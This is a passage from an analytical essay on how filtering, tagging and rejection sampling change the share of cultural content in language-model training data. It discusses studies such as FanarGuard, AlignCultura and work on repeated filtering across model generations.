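| Everything else | 22% / 3% | 19% / 4% |

If subject $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of a dataset and a share $c_k$ of its prompts are cultural, the total is

$$C=\sum_k w_k c_k$$

Mathematics dominates Dolci and has little cultural content, which lowers the dataset's overall share of cultural content. If UltraFeedback had the same mix of subjects as Dolci, its share would fall from 18% to about 10%, below Dolci's 12%.

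The same calculation helps explain the fall from 65% in the web pages to 12% in Dolci. The web pages would be 35% cultural if they had Dolci's mix of subjects, and Dolci would be 26% cultural if it had theirs. The change of subjects therefore accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the fall, depending on which dataset's rates are used. The rest comes from lower rates within subjects, which may be partly because the comparison is between whole pages and prompts.

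The overall cultural share of a dataset can therefore mislead a developer who uses it as a target. Deleting half of Dolci's mathematics data would raise its cultural share, and adding more would lower it, even though the cultural examples stayed the same. Training on more mathematics might still make a model forget some of what it knew. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs.

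### What a culture tag detects

People often disagree about whether and how a prompt is cultural. Sahu and colleagues had three native speakers tag Aya prompts in each of seven language groups. Their agreement on the culture tag (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Command A's agreement with their majority tag ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. For the place tag, its agreement was at least 0.85 in every group except Korean.

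These scores measure agreement on which of all the culture categories applies. Agreement may be higher on the simpler question of whether a prompt is cultural at all, which the funnel depends on. Random tagging mistakes are also unlikely to cause a drop as large as the one from web pages to mathematics problems. The tags are much less reliable for deciding whether to keep a particular example.

A second check used four benchmarks that each focus on one type of cultural content. Command A chose the expected type for 68% to 100% of the prompts. However, its instructions contained sample prompts from the same four benchmarks, so this was an easy test.

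The father's question names no country, custom or festival. It might still be tagged as cultural, because Command A's instructions include one workplace question that counts as cultural without naming a place. But across the main training datasets and ShareLM, only 19% of requests for practical guidance received a cultural tag. A filter that kept only tagged examples would probably discard most questions like his, where the answer makes unstated cultural assumptions.

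Place tags are more reliable, and they can reveal imbalances that language labels don't show. Of the Spanish-language cultural web pages with a place tag, 32% were about Spain, 13% about Mexico and 13% about Argentina. Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places covered, but the overall share of cultural content soon stopped rising. A developer who wants advice for families in Lima would therefore do better to look for pages about Peru than to add more Spanish text.

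### Training on the cultural part

In the first of two experiments, Sahu and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on culturally tagged examples. They translated 50,000 English Dolci prompts into 66 languages, which gave 3.1 million examples, and kept the 15% with a cultural tag.

The second experiment compared two copies of the Tiny Aya base model, both trained on all 3.1 million examples, one with tags and one without. It used five tests, including BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. Each table cell shows the score without the change, then the difference in points.

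| Test | Cultural examples only | All examples, with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8, +0.2 | 65.4, +8.0 |
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 32.8, −0.8 | 30.0, −1.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1, −5.0 | 55.1, 0.0 |
| Academic knowledge (Global-MMLU) | 53.5, −1.6 | 44.9, +2.3 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 67.0, 0.0 | 41.3, +6.0 |

Filtering seems not to be worthwhile here, since it brought almost no gain on norms and a clear loss in mathematics. Part of the reason may be that the 475,000 selected examples come from only about 7,000 English prompts, each translated into up to 67 languages. The filter could find prompts that mentioned culture, but the translated data contained no questions that an Indonesian had asked. Sahu and colleagues suggest that deliberately collected cultural data may work better than filtering.

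Selection rules may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) compared ways of choosing subsets of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese data by linguistic features. A choice that helped one family of models could harm another, so a developer would have to retest the rule after changing the base model.

### Keeping everything and adding tags

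In the tagged version, each prompt ends with labels for its subject, task, place, language and type of cultural content, and the response begins with the same labels. The researchers removed all the labels from half the prompts and randomly dropped about half the labels from each example. This trains the model to infer missing labels. For example, when asked about visiting a Korean colleague, the model can first write that the question concerns conduct in Korea, then answer.

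The eight-point gain on norms depends heavily on how the model is tested. Sahu and colleagues also report results for English questions and for models that reason step by step before answering. These are the changes in NormAd scores, in points.

| Questions and answers | Cultural examples only | All examples, with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Many languages, direct answer | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| Many languages, reasoning first | +0.4 | −3.9 |
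| English, direct answer | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| English, reasoning first | +1.2 | −3.7 |

The main results use the first row, which has the largest gain for tags and the smallest for selection. Averaged over all four rows, selection gained 1.3 points and tags gained 0.8. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The contrast between direct answers and reasoning is harder to dismiss. In another pair of models, trained only on English data, tags raised scores by 11 to 16 points for direct answers and slightly lowered them for answers with reasoning. Writing the tags may work as a very short piece of reasoning, because it makes the model identify the country and the kind of question first. A model that reasons at length may do this without tags.

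The experiment also can't show that the culture tags were responsible. The model learned the subject, task and place tags at the same time, and the rise in academic knowledge suggests a more general benefit. A third copy with all the tags except the culture tags would separate these effects.

### What tags can and cannot supply

A tag can help a model find a small group of examples inside a large dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 examples of advice concern Indonesia. Without tags, the other 199,000 may largely determine how the model gives advice. With tags, the model can learn that the 1,000 belong together and draw on them when a question comes from Jakarta. In their summary, Sahu and colleagues describe the method as making the cultural content more explicit, not making the data "more cultural".

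Tags can't add missing facts, which fits the small drop in everyday knowledge. They also can't improve a bad response. If 900 of those thousand examples contain the care-home checklist in Indonesian, the model learns from the place tag that the checklist is the Indonesian answer. Command A tagged only prompts, so a stereotyped response and a thoughtful one to the same question would have the same tags.

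Ratings from people in Indonesia would help. Alongside the place tag, a developer could record whether local readers accepted the response, or what share did. The model could then learn from the checklist as an example of an answer that most of them rejected.

### FanarGuard: scoring answers against Arab norms

Deciding what to remove requires judging the response as well as the prompt. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) presents a filter that reads both, in Arabic or English, and gives two scores from 1 to 5, one for harmlessness and one for agreement with Arab norms. A developer chooses the score below which the filter blocks a response. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes the filter as a safeguard on inputs and outputs while people use a chatbot. Developers could also use the scores to remove training examples, but Fatehkia and colleagues did not test this.

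Their data contains 468,000 prompt–response pairs with safety scores and 434,000 with cultural scores, all assigned by model judges. Many pairs have both scores. About 80% of the pairs went into training.

The team chose topics for the new cultural examples by looking at responses that users of the Fanar chatbot had flagged. The final list includes polygamy, inheritance law, abortion, halal food and apostasy, but not care for ageing parents. Language models wrote about 22,000 questions on these topics. Other models, instructed either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values or to reflect Western liberal ones, answered them.

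This design trains the filter to recognise sharp contrasts between two broad regions. Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately set aside differences among Arab societies. These differences can be large, as ArabPref's entries on alcohol showed, and a filter with one Arab score cannot reflect them.

Three bilingual annotators rated 1,448 answers to 1,008 sensitive questions so that the filter could be compared with people. The table shows the average error in points and a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

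| Rater | Average error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, compared with the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| FanarGuard, 4-billion-parameter version | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| A general model judge | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The filter was clearly better than a general model judge. It also matched the annotators on average error, although the comparison slightly favours the filter because the team compared it with the average of three people, which is steadier than the average of two. The filter's lower agreement score suggests that it was worse than a person at separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. A filter can keep its average error low by avoiding extreme scores, but a developer who has to set a cutoff score needs it to separate the two kinds of answer.

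The scoring rules create a bigger problem for advice. An answer that balances conflicting values without clearly deferring to regional norms should score a 3. The team also used the lowest cultural score from its panel of judges, so one strict judge could decide the result. Suppose an Egyptian woman asks whether she may move her father into a care home, and the answer weighs his dignity against her exhaustion. A developer who keeps only answers that score 4 or above could discard this one and keep one that simply tells her to honour her elders.

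### AlignCultura: uneven survival

In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers and a judge discards those that fail a test. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) used this method to build a set of English questions and answers about culture.

1. Mistral 7B sorted existing prompts into UNESCO's categories of culture, such as festivals, crafts and libraries.
2. Llama 3.1 8B wrote more prompts for categories with fewer than 100. After a program removed near-duplicates, 1,769 prompts remained.
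3. GPT-4.1 wrote up to three answers to each prompt.
4. Llama judged whether each answer was helpful, harmless and honest. An answer had to pass all three tests.
5. If every answer failed, Llama explained why and GPT-4.1 tried again, up to twice. If these attempts failed too, the team dropped the prompt.

The final set has 1,500 prompts, so 85% survived. That average conceals very uneven results.

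| Category | Before judging | After judging |
|---|---|---|
| Festivals | 391 | 387 |
| Crafts | 110 | 108 |
| Books | 22 | 5 |
| Libraries | 23 | 2 |
| Industrial design | 18 | 1 |
| Opera | 27 | 1 |

Llama wrote more prompts to fill thin categories, but in 24 of the 30 categories the final count is the same as before this expansion. The new prompts may have been poor, or a small judge model may have rejected accurate answers because it lacked knowledge of the subject. The published counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

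Kashyap and colleagues used the finished set to compare existing models. They did not train one model on the filtered answers and another on the unfiltered ones, so it is unclear whether the filter improves a model's behaviour. The tests also don't require a member of the relevant culture to approve anything, so an answer that compares care homes by price could pass if it is helpful, harmless and honest.

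### A filter needs something to choose from

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing a suitable answer, the chance of getting at least one in $K$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

AlignCultura allows up to nine attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 61%. If $p$ is 0.1%, that chance is less than 1%, and a perfect judge would reject nearly every set of nine. Feedback can raise $p$ if it adds new information, such as the fact that the siblings have agreed to pay for a helper. The feedback in AlignCultura concerns general quality and adds no cultural content.

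A stricter judge can't add rare answers to the pool, because it only removes more of the others. The developer has to change what goes into the pool, by asking local people to write answers or by finding cultural topics for new examples, as Zeng and colleagues do.

### What repeated filtering does

A filter can look almost fair and still remove a great deal after several rounds. Suppose cultural content makes up 10% of a dataset, and each filter keeps 80% of it and 90% of everything else. If $s_0$ is the starting share and $a$ and $b$ are the two survival rates, the share after $n$ rounds is

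$$s_n=\frac{s_0a^n}{s_0a^n+(1-s_0)b^n}$$

Suppose a set of 10,000 examples includes 1,000 cultural ones. After one round of filtering, the cultural share falls from 10% to 9.0%, which would be easy to overlook. After five rounds, it is 5.8%, and only 328 of the cultural examples remain.

The rounds could be five filters in one pipeline or five generations of models, each trained on filtered text from the one before, provided that every model reproduces the mix in its training data. Across generations, new material can halt the decline. If fresh text with the original 10% cultural share makes up 30% of the data after each filter, the cultural share settles at about 8%.

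No published experiment appears to have tracked cultural content through several rounds of filtering. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that repeated training on model output would entrench dominant viewpoints, but it is a position paper. Zhang and colleagues trained models on survey answers and measured a loss of differences between countries, but only over one round.

The closest evidence concerns rare words. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained ten generations of models, each on text generated by the previous one. Without a filter, 59% of the original range of rare words survived. Keeping a random half of the text left 57%, while keeping the half to which the model assigned the highest probability left only 5%.

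Filters of this kind favour text that resembles most other text, so they could plausibly remove uncommon customs in the same way. But rare words are an imperfect sign of cultural content. A filter could remove text that mentions *rendang*, a rare word in English, but keep "my eldest brother expects to decide", which contains only common words. It could also do the reverse.

Filters that favour rare material can also preserve errors. In a separate test on simpler models and text by Darwin, Le used a filter that preferred rare words. After twelve generations, 56% of those words remained, compared with 20% without a filter, but the models became worse at predicting human text. The filter had kept rare words partly by keeping the errors around them. A filter that rewards local terms could similarly favour answers that use those terms wrongly.

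The effect of repeated filtering depends on what the filter selects for. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also trained models over ten generations, with no filter, a random filter or a quality filter. The quality filter kept passages from which another model could answer questions or write a faithful summary. Only this filter sustained the systematic link between a sentence's structure and its meaning. The study did not measure cultural content either.

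Repeated training can also preserve customs after people have abandoned them. Le tested this with invented facts about where people lived, some of which changed between model generations. When 40% of the facts changed with each generation and 30% of the training text was fresh, models that started from the previous generation's weights gave an outdated city for 21% of the people. Models that started from the original weights did so for 8%, partly because they had learned fewer of the facts. A dataset about Indonesian families could have the same problem if each version reuses answers from a time when fewer daughters worked shifts.

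Developers could use existing tools to run the missing experiment on repeated filtering. They could start with advice that people in several countries have written and rated, apply the same filter over five generations, and have local readers judge the answers after each generation. Comparing the results with those from a random filter that removes the same amount of data would show how much of the loss comes from which examples the filter removes. In an ordinary pipeline, counting the remaining examples by place after every filter would at least reveal a gap in retention rates, such as 80% versus 90%, before it compounds.
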